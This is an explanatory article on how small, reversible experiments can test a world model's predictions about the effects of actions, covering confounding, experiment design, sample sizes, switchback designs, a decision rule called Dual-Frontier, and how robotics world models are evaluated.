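# Small safe experiments to validate a world model's interventional predictions

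## What is an interventional prediction, and why can observation alone not confirm it?

A world model predicts how some part of the world will develop, including under actions that someone might take. That part can be as small as a robot arm and the cup in front of it, or as large as an economy or the climate. People build world models so that they can compare actions without suffering the consequences of the bad ones. They run each candidate action through the model and carry out the one with the best predicted result. This works only if the model correctly predicts the effects of those actions, and a model can match years of past data and still get them wrong. One remedy is to try small, reversible actions in the real world and compare the results with the model's predictions before taking any large action.

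The term "world model" is used loosely. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of object now called world models, including video generators and engines for making synthetic training data. Their broad definition covers anything that predicts or generates future states of the world. Their narrow definition requires the model to take an action as input and predict what would happen if an agent carried it out. The narrow definition is the relevant one when someone plans with the model, as in proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", which would check an AI's actions against a world model.

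A world model can make two kinds of prediction that are easy to confuse. An observational prediction describes what follows when an action happens to occur. Statisticians write it P(outcome | action), the probability of the outcome given that one sees the action. An interventional prediction describes what follows when somebody imposes the action from outside. It is written P(outcome | do(action)), where "do" means setting the action to a given value regardless of what would otherwise have determined it.

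Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) distinguish observing from intervening in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among members of the population who happen to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution Y would have across the whole population if an intervention gave everyone that value. In their example, ice cream sales rise and fall with violent crime because hot weather increases both. Low sales are therefore good evidence that crime is low, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate.

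### A relief valve with the wrong sign

In the ice cream case common sense supplies the right answer. A case with a real effect is more instructive.

The pressure in a tank is 4 bar half the time and 10 bar the other half. Operators always open a relief valve at 10 bar and never at 4 bar. Opening the valve lowers the pressure by 3 bar, and leaving it closed does not change the pressure. A log records the valve's position and the pressure shortly afterwards.

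The logs show 7 bar whenever the valve is open and 4 bar whenever it is closed. A model that learns this pattern fits the logs perfectly. It will also pass the usual test on held-out entries, because the same operator habit produced them. But an engineer who uses the model to predict the effect of opening the valve will get +3 bar, when the true effect is −3.

If someone opened the valve regardless of the pressure, half the tanks would go from 4 bar to 1 and half from 10 to 7, for an average of 4. If someone kept it closed regardless, half would stay at 4 and half at 10, for an average of 7. These interventional averages are the reverse of those in the logs, which are 7 for open and 4 for closed.

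The observational and interventional predictions differ because the starting pressure influences both the operators' action and the later reading. Statisticians call this confounding. It also occurs in real plants. Box (1966) gives the example of an operator whose standing procedure is to cut the flow of a reactant whenever a certain temperature runs high. An equation fitted to that plant's records will mix the effects of the operator's habit with those of the chemistry.

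If the operators instead toss a coin each time and open the valve on heads, half the openings will be on tanks at 4 bar, which never happened before. The readings after opening are now 1 and 7 (average 4), and the readings with the valve closed are 4 and 10 (average 7), so the difference is −3. The first opening at 4 bar contradicts the model before the averages settle, because the model predicts 7 bar after any opening and the reading is 1.

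The coin works because it replaces the starting pressure as the cause of the action. The tanks whose valves are opened and those whose valves stay closed then have the same mix of high and low starting pressures, apart from chance differences. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive formally that in a properly randomised experiment P(outcome | action) equals P(outcome | do(action)), whatever else affects the outcome. The drawback is that on tails the operators leave a tank at 10 bar with its relief valve closed, and the valve is presumably there to prevent tanks from staying at that pressure.

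### When would the logs have been enough?

Suppose that, instead of using the coin, we had kept better records and logged the starting pressure. The table compares the tank's true behaviour with two wrong models. In one, the valve does nothing, and a tank at 10 bar settles to 7 bar by itself. The other is the model fitted to the logs.

| Starting pressure | Valve | In the logs? | True result | "Valve does nothing" | Fitted model |
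|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bar | closed | yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 bar | open | yes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 bar | open | never | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 bar | closed | never | 10 | 7 | 4 |

All three columns match in every situation the operators recorded. They differ in the two that never arose, so the average effect of opening is −3, 0 or +3 bar depending on which column is correct. Another ten years of logs would add more copies of the top two rows, and a more powerful learning algorithm doesn't help because it has the same two rows to learn from. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) makes the same point about neural networks, which cannot in general recover the effects of interventions from observational data alone, however flexible they are.

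Logged data reveal the effect of an action under two main conditions. Every common cause of the action and the outcome must be recorded, and the logs must contain enough examples of each action in each kind of situation. The second condition is called positivity. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on world models for robot manipulation, proves that under these conditions observational and interventional predictions coincide for every action the data support. The proof also needs two milder assumptions, roughly that the robot carried out the recorded action and that setting the action from outside changes nothing else.

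Where both conditions hold, the calculation is short. Write z for the recorded common cause. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z), summed over the values of z.

The formula takes the outcome of the action within each group, then averages these outcomes, weighting each group by its share of the population. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply it to 700 patients, 357 of them men, in data where the drug looks harmful if one ignores sex. Among men, 93% recover with the drug and 87% without it. Among women, the figures are 73% and 69%. Weighting by the shares of men and women gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without, a benefit of about 5 percentage points. Here too the raw comparison has the wrong sign, but it can be corrected from the records because some men and some women took the drug and some of each did not. For the tank, the formula requires the result of opening the valve at 4 bar,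 and the records contain no such case.

Even a log with many examples of every action may not confirm an interventional prediction. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives a small counterexample. A demonstrator sees a hidden signal, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and copies it as the action. In one world the outcome equals the action, and in another it equals the signal and the action has no effect. Both worlds produce the same logs, with many examples of both actions. But setting the action to 1 regardless of the signal yields outcome 1 every time in the first world and half the time in the second. The original valve log, which omits the starting pressure, has both this defect and the coverage defect.

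According to Yu, Zhang and colleagues, the conditions are met in fully instrumented simulators and in many tabletop robot set-ups, where the log records all the information available to the controller. They are generally not met when a model learns from videos of people, because nobody recorded the actions and a second model has to infer them. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about systems built from several language-model components, in which hidden factors can influence both the choice of action and its outcome. In medicine, the doctor usually knows something about the patient that is not in the database.

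The logs alone cannot show whether they omit a common cause, so judging this requires knowledge of how the data arose. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that ordinary probability theory can handle causal questions, but acknowledges that no universal rule leads from the observed distribution to the one under intervention. Someone has to assume which parts of the process the intervention changes and which it leaves unchanged.

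A digital twin is a simulation that predicts how a real process will respond to interventions. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) call a twin interventionally correct if, for every sequence of actions, its distribution of outcomes matches the real one. They show that even infinite observational data cannot certify this without further assumptions, though observational data can sometimes refute it. Suppose the tank can only hold between 0 and 12 bar. In half the log entries, the valve was open and the pressure came to 7 bar. In the other half, nobody knows what opening the valve would have done, but the result must lie between 0 and 12. The average after always opening the valve must therefore lie between 3.5 and 9.5 bar. This method of bounds comes from the economist Charles Manski, and Cornish and colleagues extend it to sequences of actions.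 A model that predicts an average of 2 bar is wrong, and showing this requires no assumptions about the operators. But the bounds contain both the true average of 4 bar and the fitted model's prediction of 7, so they cannot show that the fitted model is wrong.

A novel action is the extreme case. It fails the coverage condition by definition, since no log contains its result. Yu quantifies the resulting loss with an example in which the logs show only a familiar action, worth ½. A new action is worth 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, and the logs are identical in both, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. Someone who has only the logs and chooses the new action with probability p loses (1 − p)/2 on average in the good world and p/2 in the bad one. The larger of these losses is always at least ¼. One trial of the new action reveals which world it is, and after that the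 loss is zero. The proof somewhat overstates the advantage of experiments, because it assumes that outcomes contain no noise and that the trial itself causes no loss.

Predicting an action's effect without trying it requires an assumption about how that effect follows from known ones. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) shows that predicting the effects of interventions outside the range of the data requires strong assumptions about the shape of the relationship, for instance that it continues in a straight line.

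### Valid for which use?

The fitted valve model can still predict pressure correctly from observation. A supervisor in another building might want to know the pressure but see only a lamp that lights when the valve is open. When the lamp is lit, the model's prediction of 7 bar is always correct as long as the operators keep their habit. But the same model is misleading for anyone deciding whether to open the valve.

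Validation, the comparison of a model's predictions with the real world, is therefore always for a stated use and a stated range of conditions. Yu and colleagues list different uses of a world model and require different evidence for each. A model for generating video may only need to produce video that looks right, while a model for planning has to respond correctly to changes in the action. The evidence must be stronger still if an optimiser will search the model for the best action, because optimisers tend to choose actions whose value the model overestimates. Because of this tendency, called model exploitation, a good average score is only limited reassurance. The range of conditions matters as much as the use. Someone who has opened the valve briefly at 4 bar and seen the predicted drop has learned something about brief openings near 4 bar, but less about an hour-long opening at 20 bar.

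### Predict, try, compare, decide

If observation cannot confirm an interventional prediction, somebody has to intervene. Box said that to learn what interfering with a system does, "you have to interfere with it (not just passively observe it)", according to MacTutor, the history-of-mathematics archive at St Andrews. The proposal is to intervene on a small scale first, in four steps.

1. Predict. Before anyone acts, the modellers write down what the model predicts for a small version of the action, how far off the result may be, and what rival models predict.
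2. Try a small, reversible version. Size here covers strength, the share of people or places the action reaches, and duration. An action is reversible if the system can return, at acceptable cost, to a state as good as the one before.
3. Compare the result with the prediction. Yu recommends testing several different actions from the same starting state, which shows whether the model has the effect of the action right and not just the usual course of events.
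4. Decide whether to enlarge the action, repeat the test, repair the model or give up. A stopping rule, a condition for halting that the team sets beforehand, keeps enthusiasm from making this decision.

For the tank, an operator might open the valve for a few seconds at 4 bar and then let it refill. The pressure falls slightly. This rules out both the fitted model, which predicted a rise, and the "valve does nothing" model, which predicted no change.

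Industry has long worked in a similar way. Box (1957) described "Evolutionary Operation", a way of running a plant that builds an improvement procedure into normal production, using simple statistics and placing little demand on scientific staff. He reported considerable success with it over several years. His aim was higher productivity, which requires less of an experiment than validating a model for a later, larger action.

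One difficulty is that the test itself may be unsafe. The operator who opens the valve at 4 bar needs some reason to think this is harmless, and the obvious place to look is the model being tested. If equipment downstream fails below 2 bar, fully opening the valve will break it, but the operator can't foresee this from the fitted model, which predicts 7 bar.

Extrapolation is applying a result outside the range of interventions in which it was measured. For example, opening a valve for a few seconds may lower the pressure by 0.3 bar. We can't tell from this short test whether opening it for ten times as long would lower the pressure by 3 bar, because that depends on how the flow behaves as the pressure drops.

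Some actions cannot be tried at all. For example, researchers cannot release a self-spreading organism on a small scale and then recall it. They can test it in a closed greenhouse, but that is a different action, so they must argue that the result carries over to an open release.

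## How is a small experiment designed so that a wrong model would fail it?

The tank's engineers need to distinguish between three models of what happens when the valve is opened at 4 bar. One predicts that the pressure will fall, another that it won't change, and the third, which was fitted to the logs, that it will rise. The engineers plan to open the valve for only a few seconds and assume that any effect will be a tenth as large as with a full opening, so the models predict changes of −0.3, 0 and +0.3 bar.

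### Write the prediction down first

The written prediction should include the time of the gauge reading and be narrow enough to fail, such as −0.3 bar, give or take 0.05. With a margin of 1 bar instead, the prediction could not fail in this test because it would cover what all three models predict.

The engineers need to write the prediction down beforehand because an engineer who has already seen a fall of 0.1 bar can usually find a reason, such as a sticky valve or a cold morning, why the model would have predicted it. And if the model has an adjustable flow rate, refitting that rate to the new reading will remove the discrepancy.

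### Choose an action on which rival models disagree

A model can pass a test because it is right or because every plausible model would have passed. To rule out the second explanation, the designers need another model that fits the same past data but predicts a different result for the test.

*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes a procedure for testing two rival models against each other. The experimenter fits both models to the data so far, finds the action where the squared difference between their predictions is largest, tries it, refits both models and repeats. With more than two models, the experimenter compares the two that currently fit best. If one of the models is right, the next result should be close to its prediction and far from the other's.

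A rival model with adjustable parameters may be able to match the favoured model's predictions. *A robust optimization approach to experimental design for model discrimination* (2011) therefore looks for experiments that separate the models even when their parameters are set to make their responses as similar as possible. A team with only one model, which is probably the usual situation, can use another version of that model as the rival. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) suggests comparing the best-fitting parameters with a set near the edge of what the data allow.

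Maximising disagreement can make a test unsafe, because models often disagree most about extreme actions. For the tank, fully opening the valve at 4 bar and leaving it closed at 10 bar separate the three models equally well, but leaving a relief valve closed at high pressure is too dangerous to justify as a test.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) assigns each intervention a cost that grows with its distance from the current state. The procedure keeps every candidate model that fits the data, runs the lowest-cost intervention on which two of them disagree, and discards the candidates that the result contradicts. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention below a cost limit. If the true system was among the original candidates, all the remaining ones correctly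 predict the results of those interventions, including the ones nobody ran.

One such experiment tested image classifiers. Each image contains three handwritten digits. One is a pointer, which selects the digit on the left if the pointer is below 5 and the digit on the right otherwise. The label records whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could use the colours and ignore the shapes. Ordinary networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. After an edit to a single digit, they gave a different answer from the shape-based rule 26% of the time.

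The audit covered 18 networks that the team had built for it, with 10 images for each. In the main setting, it needed an average of 13.6 edits per image and totalled 4.0 on the paper's cost measure, compared with 33.9 for random edits with the same stopping test. For the 15 networks that the candidate models could describe, the true behaviour was among the candidates on 96% of images, and every certificate on those images was correct. On the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

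The problem was more serious in the other three networks, which contained an internal route that none of the candidate models included. When the auditors could also set an internal signal directly, 97% of runs at the largest cost limit ended with an invalid certificate. All the candidates made the same wrong prediction about this signal's effect, so the procedure gave the auditors no reason to test it. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates.

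A test plan should include some actions on which all the candidate models agree, because they may all be wrong. Khanzadeh and colleagues calculate that catching such a shared error takes ln(1/β)/ρ random checks, where ρ is the share of interventions the candidates get wrong and β is the accepted chance of missing the error. If the candidates are wrong about a tenth of interventions, 30 random checks have a 95% chance of revealing it.

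### Randomise, or start from the same state

Choosing a good action doesn't help if the operators carry it out only when conditions suit them. Deciding by coin toss prevents this, and both options can be ones the team already considers safe. At 4 bar, the options for the tank are a brief opening or no opening.

Even a little randomness in routine operation can be useful. When Khanzadeh and colleagues gave one digit in ten a random colour, the networks' disagreement with the shape-based rule fell from 26% to 3% as the training set grew.

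If the system can be reset, as many robot set-ups can, experimenters can run different actions from the same starting state. This removes the differences between starting states, which also reduces noise. If the outcomes of two runs from the same start have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between them is a tenth of what it would be for uncorrelated runs, so the experiment needs about a tenth as many pairs. An economy or a patient cannot be reset, so experimenters have to rely on randomisation instead.

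### Decide what will count as failure

No model will match the gauge exactly, so the engineers need a margin. Khanzadeh and colleagues distinguish the largest measurement error from the tolerance, which is how far apart two predictions must be before the difference matters. If the tolerance is more than twice the largest measurement error, any test on which two models' predictions differ by more than the tolerance must eliminate at least one of the models.

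If the gauge is accurate to 0.1 bar, no reading can be within 0.1 bar of both predictions, −0.3 and 0 bar, so a single brief opening rules out at least one of them. If the gauge were accurate only to 0.2 bar, a reading of −0.15 bar would be compatible with both.

The tolerance should come from the decision that the model will support. Suppose the plan is to open the valve fully at 6 bar. The model predicts that the pressure will fall by 3 bar, to 3 bar, and equipment downstream fails below 2 bar. The actual fall can therefore exceed the prediction by at most 1 bar, a third of the predicted effect. If the effect scales with the opening time, the margin in the brief test is 0.1 bar on a predicted fall of 0.3 bar, so a fall of more than 0.4 bar should stop the plan. The gauge is good enough to reject the "valve does nothing" model, but the engineers must average many readings to check this smaller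 margin.

### How many trials does this take?

A standard rule gives the number of trials in each of two equal groups as

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where σ² is the variance of individual outcomes and δ is the difference to be detected. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) calls it a widely adopted rule of thumb. It assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists (the power).

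The 16 comes from a short calculation. Each group's average has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/n. The standard error is the square root of that variance, and δ must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors to meet both conditions. Squaring gives δ² = 7.84 × 2σ²/n, so n = 15.68σ²/δ², which rounds to 16σ²/δ².

Put the tank in a busy plant where other processes make the pressure vary with a standard deviation of 3 bar. A full opening changes the pressure by 3 bar, so the rule gives 16 trials per group. If the effect is proportional to the dose (here, the opening time), a tenth of the dose changes the pressure by 0.3 bar:

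n ≈ 16 × 3²/0.3² = 1,600 per group.

*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out that the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a sensible estimate of the effect is important. If the effect is proportional to the dose, a tenth of the dose needs a hundred times the sample.

Replacing sixteen full doses with 1,600 tenth-doses makes the total dose ten times as high. If harm is also proportional to dose, the expected total harm is ten times as high too, although no single trial does much damage. The low dose is still the better choice when the main concern is a breakdown at full strength, but it is less attractive when the concern is a small harm to each of many people.

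The effect may also fall faster than the dose. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, a tenth of the dose has a hundredth of the effect, and detecting it takes 160,000 trials per group. Below a threshold dose there may be no effect, and then no sample is large enough.

Radiation research needs very large samples to detect the effects of small doses. *CT Scans and Cancer Risks* cites an estimate that if 1,000 people are enough to evaluate a dose of 1,000 millisieverts, a dose of 100 millisieverts needs 100,000 people and a dose of 10 millisieverts needs 10 million. *Radiation Exposure and Lifetime Attributable Risk of Cancer Incidence and Mortality* gives the same inverse-square relation and adds that about 42% of people develop cancer at some point anyway, which makes a small increase hard to see.

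When an experiment tests a model, δ is the gap between that model's prediction and a rival's. Showing that the valve has an effect requires detecting a difference of 3 bar from zero. Distinguishing a model that predicts −3 bar from a rival that predicts −2 bar requires detecting a difference of only 1 bar, which takes 144 trials per group in the same plant.

### Why "no harm detected" is weak evidence

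If the engineers reduce the dose to a tenth but keep 16 trials per group, their chance of detecting the effect is about 6%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. They could accurately report that the test "found no significant effect", but they would have learned almost nothing. The test would also probably miss a harmful side effect of that size.

If each trial has probability p of causing a rare harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three and recommends for samples above 30. After 300 trials without harm, the true rate could still be 1%. For 16 trials, which is too few for the rule, the exact calculation gives 17%.

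*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also considers how thoroughly investigators looked for harm and how long they followed patients. A one-month trial will miss a harm that takes a year to appear, however many people take part. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule can overstate how often some harms occur, because it gives an upper limit, and that limit is high when a small trial finds no cases. The limit applies only to the dose used in the trial.

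It is more useful to decide beforehand how much harm is acceptable and to clear the action only if the results rule out anything greater. A small, noisy test then fails to clear the action, whereas looking for "significant harm" in the same results tends to clear it.

### Switch the action on and off

When there is only one unit, such as a single tank or city, experimenters cannot form two groups, but they can compare the unit with itself at different times.

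Drift can distort the measured effect of an action. Suppose the pressure falls by 0.1 bar an hour for unrelated reasons, and the action lowers it by a further 0.3 bar while the action is on. If the engineers leave the action off for two hours and then on for two, the hourly readings are 4.0, 3.9, 3.5 and 3.4 bar. The average is 0.5 bar lower with the action on, but that difference includes drift. If they use the order off, on, on, off, the readings are 4.0, 3.6, 3.5 and 3.7 bar, and the difference is 0.3 bar, which is the effect of the action alone.

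That order cancels a steady drift exactly. Real drift can have any shape, so randomising the order and switching many times is safer. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) say in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* that such designs are among the most common in the technology sector, for example at ride-hailing platforms. Climate scientists have considered using periodic forcing, which is regular on-off switching, to detect weak effects.

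Switching fails if the action's effect persists into the next period, which statisticians call carryover. A tank that takes two hours to refill will still be low when the "off" period begins, so the comparison will understate the effect. Longer periods reduce this problem but allow fewer switches. Bojinov and colleagues derive the best schedule for a given length of carryover and show how to estimate that length from the data. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes a design that switches several units in a balanced pattern, which improves precision while remaining robust to carryover. These methods don't work for an effect that never wears off, because the system never returns to its "off" state for a second comparison.

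### When is there enough evidence to act?

After these tests, someone still has to decide whether a model with known errors is good enough for a particular action. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for this decision and proves that watching an agent's ordinary behaviour cannot replace testing.

Suppose an AI agent plans with a world model and earns 0 points where 10 were available. The model may have predicted badly, or the agent's decision rule may have used the predictions poorly. Zhu and colleagues separate the two causes by asking what the same decision rule would have earned with a perfect model. Any loss that would remain with a perfect model is due to the rule, and the rest is due to the agent's model. The model's share can be negative, since a wrong model sometimes leads a poor rule to a good action.

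The proof uses three actions, A, B and C. A always earns 0 and C always earns 10. The model predicts 0 for every action. The decision rule compares only A and B and chooses A in a tie, so the agent picks A every time.

If B would always have earned 10, an agent with a perfect model would have chosen it, so the model caused the whole loss. If B would have earned nothing, a perfect model would have changed nothing, and the whole loss comes from the agent's rule, which never considers C. If B would have succeeded only some of the time, the model and the rule each caused part of the loss. Because the agent never tries B, its record is the same in all three cases.

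Any estimate of the rule's share based on this record must therefore be off by at least 5 points on average, half the loss, in at least one of the cases. Always guessing 5 does as well as any method. More episodes don't reduce this error, and neither does inspecting the model and the decision rule. The model was also perfectly accurate about A, the only action anyone could check. Repeated trials of B would show what the rule's share is.

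The practical difficulty is that a team with a failing agent doesn't know what to repair. Zhu and colleagues avoid the question of blame and ask whether the evidence supports one specific change, from a reference behaviour to a candidate behaviour. They use three numbers:

- S, the candidate's predicted advantage over the reference;
- B, a bound on how far errors in the world model could distort that advantage;
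- ξ, a bound on the error in estimating S from a limited number of simulated runs.

The rule admits the candidate only if S − B − ξ is greater than zero. If the predicted advantage S is 5 and the bounds B and ξ are 3 and 1, the margin is 1, so the rule admits the action. The true advantage is then at least 1, provided the bounds hold. If B is 6 instead, the margin is −2. The action may still be good, but the evidence allows a loss of up to 2, so it goes to further testing. The rule sets aside a candidate whose predicted advantage is no larger than ξ, because it may not look better even inside the model.

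More simulation reduces ξ but not B. Reducing B from 6 to below 4, the point at which the action would pass, requires collecting real-world evidence or improving the model. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) develops a related certificate whose parts indicate the cause of any failure. The model's error may be too large, the planner may have moved too far from the training data, or the predicted gain may be too small.

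General accuracy cannot replace B. If two actions are nearly equal, an arbitrarily small error in the model can reverse their order. But a model can be completely wrong about something that doesn't affect the outcome and still rank every action correctly. Longer plans also need more accuracy. In the general bound that Zhu and colleagues derive, if each step earns at most 1, an error of one percentage point in each predicted transition can change the comparison of two plans by up to 0.12 for 4-step plans and 1.32 for 12-step plans.

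### The price of certainty

The amount of evidence this rule needs grows with the inverse square of the advantage, as in the sample-size formula. Zhu and colleagues consider an action that succeeds with probability ½ + γ in one possible world and ½ − γ in another, while the alternative succeeds half the time. They prove a lower limit on the number of trials for any method, including one that chooses each trial based on earlier results. With at most a 5% chance of error in either world, telling 60% from 40% takes at least 17 trials, and telling 51% from 49% takes at least 1,657.

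One set of controlled experiments used artificial worlds with 16 states, four actions and 4, 8 or 12 steps. One experiment compared 400 pairs of worlds that shared a model and a passive record but differed in one untried action. A method for assigning the loss was right 50.25% of the time using the record alone, which is about chance, and every time with enough targeted trials.

In 11,520 planning and teaching requests, accepting every action that looked good in the model led to harmful choices 5.10% of the time, and the rule reduced this to 0.30%. In another experiment, three agents were given the same number of real trials. The agent without the rule made 44 harmful updates, the one that used the rule and spread its trials evenly made 10, and the one that directed its trials at the undecided comparisons made 4. The amount of evidence needed also scaled closely to the theory, with a measured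 exponent of 2.014 and a predicted exponent of 2.

A single audit of the whole world supported 200 later decisions with 664 real trials, while a new audit for each decision would have taken 350,400. Reusing the audit this way depends on the world staying the same between decisions. The theory allows for a known maximum drift by widening the bounds, but a large drift would soon make them useless.

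Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on software agents that call external tools. A world model called Qwen-AgentWorld proposed revisions to the calls, and the researchers compared several rules for accepting them. The table gives the average success rate over three benchmarks.

| Rule for accepting revisions | Llama-3.1-8B agent | Qwen3-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never accept | 63.46% | 73.95% |
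| Always accept | 50.81% | 50.66% |
| Accept if repeated proposals agree | 80.05% | 80.96% |
| Dual-Frontier rule | 91.62% | 92.03% |

Dual-Frontier accepted about 58% of revisions for each agent. The accepted revisions had an average loss score of 28.20% for Llama and 18.23% for Qwen, compared with 67.68% and 78.20% for the best competing rule. Llama's success rate fell to 87.31% without the model-error bound and to 90.61% without the estimation bound. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, averaged 84.61% on the same benchmarks.

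These tool-use figures call for caution because some of them are inconsistent with each other. On the BFCL v4 benchmark, a rule based on the model's confidence accepted 99.50% of the revisions for Llama. Since all the rules chose among the same revisions, its success rate should be within half a percentage point of the rate for always accepting, but the paper reports 35.12% for the confidence rule and 22.50% for always accepting. A detail the paper doesn't describe may explain the gap, but for now the controlled experiments are better evidence for the rule than the benchmarks are.

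### Where the guarantees stop

The bound B has to come from somewhere, and both of the main methods in *Dual-Frontier* rely on assumptions that open settings violate.

One method samples the result of every action in every state, so it requires a finite list of states and permission to try every action in each. Even for a small world with 16 states, four actions and four steps, the paper's formula requires about 250,000 trials to guarantee that the rule will recognise an advantage of 1.2 points out of a possible 4, after allowing for the model's error. A city has no such list of states and is never in exactly the same state twice.

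Being able to query every action is the more troubling requirement for safe testing. To certify a plan for the tank this way, the engineers would have to leave the valve closed at 10 bar many times, so the audit would include the dangerous actions the model was supposed to help them avoid.

The other method is calibration. The team takes past decisions whose predicted and true advantages are both known, and sets B so that a chosen share of the errors, say 95%, fall below it. This works for complicated systems, but the past cases and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled without changing the statistics. Zhu and colleagues split each benchmark into calibration and test cases, so the two were probably similar. A policy larger than any tried before is not exchangeable with its smaller predecessors. An action that an optimiser selected from millions because the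 model rated it highly is also not exchangeable with the calibration cases, unless they went through the same selection.

The guarantee also limits only the share of all requests that the rule wrongly admits, not the share of admitted actions that are harmful. If the limit is 5% and the rule admits a tenth of requests, up to half of the admitted actions could be harmful without breaking the guarantee.

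A more direct option is to run the candidate and the reference in the real world and compare the results, which doesn't rely on the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for this comparison, and it doesn't require a list of states. For results between 0 and 1, an observed advantage of 0.1 becomes convincing after about 600 pairs of runs. But every candidate needs its own real trials, and the first takes place before anyone knows whether the candidate is safe.

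## How do today's learned world models perform when their predictions are tested by acting?

In a direct test of an interventional prediction, someone assigns an action, the real system responds, and the tester compares the response with the model's forecast. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) sets out these conditions for models that predict how people react, but they apply equally well to robots and patients. Researchers who assign a treatment and measure the response without asking the model for a forecast have tested only the treatment. Scoring the model's forecasts on recorded actions does test the model, but confounding may explain its success. Much of the published evidence on learned world models does not meet all three conditions.

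### What robotics papers measure

Yu and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluate world models for robots and other physical agents, and sorted the evaluations into eight levels.

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| L0 | Does the generated video look real? |
| L1 | Does the prediction match what happened next in recordings held back from training? |
| L2 | Does the video show the task in the instruction? |
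| L3 | Do the objects obey everyday physics? |
| L4 | Does changing the action change the outcome in the right way? |
| L5 | Does the model predict success, reward and broken constraints correctly? |
| L6 | Does the model rank robot policies in the right order? |
| L7 | Do people or robots make better decisions by using the model? |

A policy here is the program that chooses the robot's actions. L4 is the first level at which a wrong interventional prediction would show up, because a video model could do well on L0 to L3 by generating the same smooth, convincing grasp whatever command the gripper receives.

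The survey covers roughly forty papers that present a world model as useful for decisions. Yu and colleagues applied a generous rule, crediting a paper with a level if it reported at least one relevant number. Even so, many papers reported only L1 and L7, the two most common levels. About a dozen compared the model's ranking of policies with a real or simulated ranking. Essentially none measured model exploitation by comparing the predicted and real value of a policy that an optimiser had found inside the model. Papers therefore often claimed more than their evidence supported, for instance by offering realistic video as evidence that a model is useful for planning.

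L7 is the most practical level, but its results are hard to interpret. DayDreamer learns policies for physical robots from its world model's predictions. Its evaluation measured how well the robots performed but did not test the model separately. A good result may therefore be due as much to the reward function, the optimiser or the training data as to the model.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, similarly distinguish between plausible models, controllable models that also predict how actions change the future, and actionable models that measurably improve behaviour. Some benchmarks have measured both plausibility and usefulness for action. WorldArena scored models on 16 measures of video quality and on their usefulness for planning, evaluating policies and generating training data. According to Yu and colleagues, the two rankings did not agree.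 RoboWM-Bench converted generated videos into robot actions and ran those actions in simulation. Video quality did not reliably predict whether they worked.

### Robot video models against real runs

The closest thing to a standard real-world check compares how often several policies succeed on a robot with how often the same policies appear to succeed inside the video model, which generates what the camera would see after each action. WorldGym makes this comparison. A study that used Google's Gemini and Veo models as a simulator also ranked policies in unfamiliar conditions and searched for unsafe behaviour. Scalable Policy Evaluation, dWorldEval and DreamDojo make related comparisons.

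These studies mostly use two statistics to summarise how well predicted and real success rates agree. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the two rates lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation measures ranking errors. Yu and colleagues define it by taking each policy, finding the largest number of places by which the model ranks it below a policy that it beats in reality, and averaging these numbers.

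Suppose four policies actually succeed in 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of runs. If the model swaps the middle two, one policy is ranked one place too low, so the rank violation is 1/4. The model still orders five of the six pairs correctly (83%), which would pass the 75% threshold that Yu and colleagues give as an illustration for tabletop tasks.

Now suppose the model predicts 85%, 80%, 75% and 70% for the same policies. The correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0, the best possible scores, and the predictions are reliable for choosing the best of the four. But replacing the worst policy with the best raises the real success rate by 60 percentage points, while the model predicts a gain of 15. If the robot's owner requires a success rate of at least 70%, all four policies qualify according to the predictions, but only one really does.

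Ranking policies is also easier than predicting the effects of their actions, because a success rate averages over whole runs. If a model overestimates the effect of a gentle push and underestimates the effect of a firm one, the two errors can cancel. The comparison also tests the model only on actions that the chosen policies take, so if an optimiser later finds a different action, the model's prediction for it is untested.

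Results from real runs are also noisy. If two policies have true success rates of 55% and 45% and experimenters try each one 20 times, the better policy ties or does worse about three times in ten. A disagreement between the model and the robot may then be due to chance in the real runs. Comparing policies of very different strength avoids this problem but makes the test easier. Using only three policies also makes it easier, because a random ranking is completely correct one time in six.

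Yu and colleagues propose a minimum that a team with a real robot could manage today:

- On a few tabletop tasks, reset the scene, run different actions from the same starting state, and check the predicted differences in the positions of the arm and objects.
- Compare predicted and real success for three to five policies of clearly different strength, and report the uncertainty.
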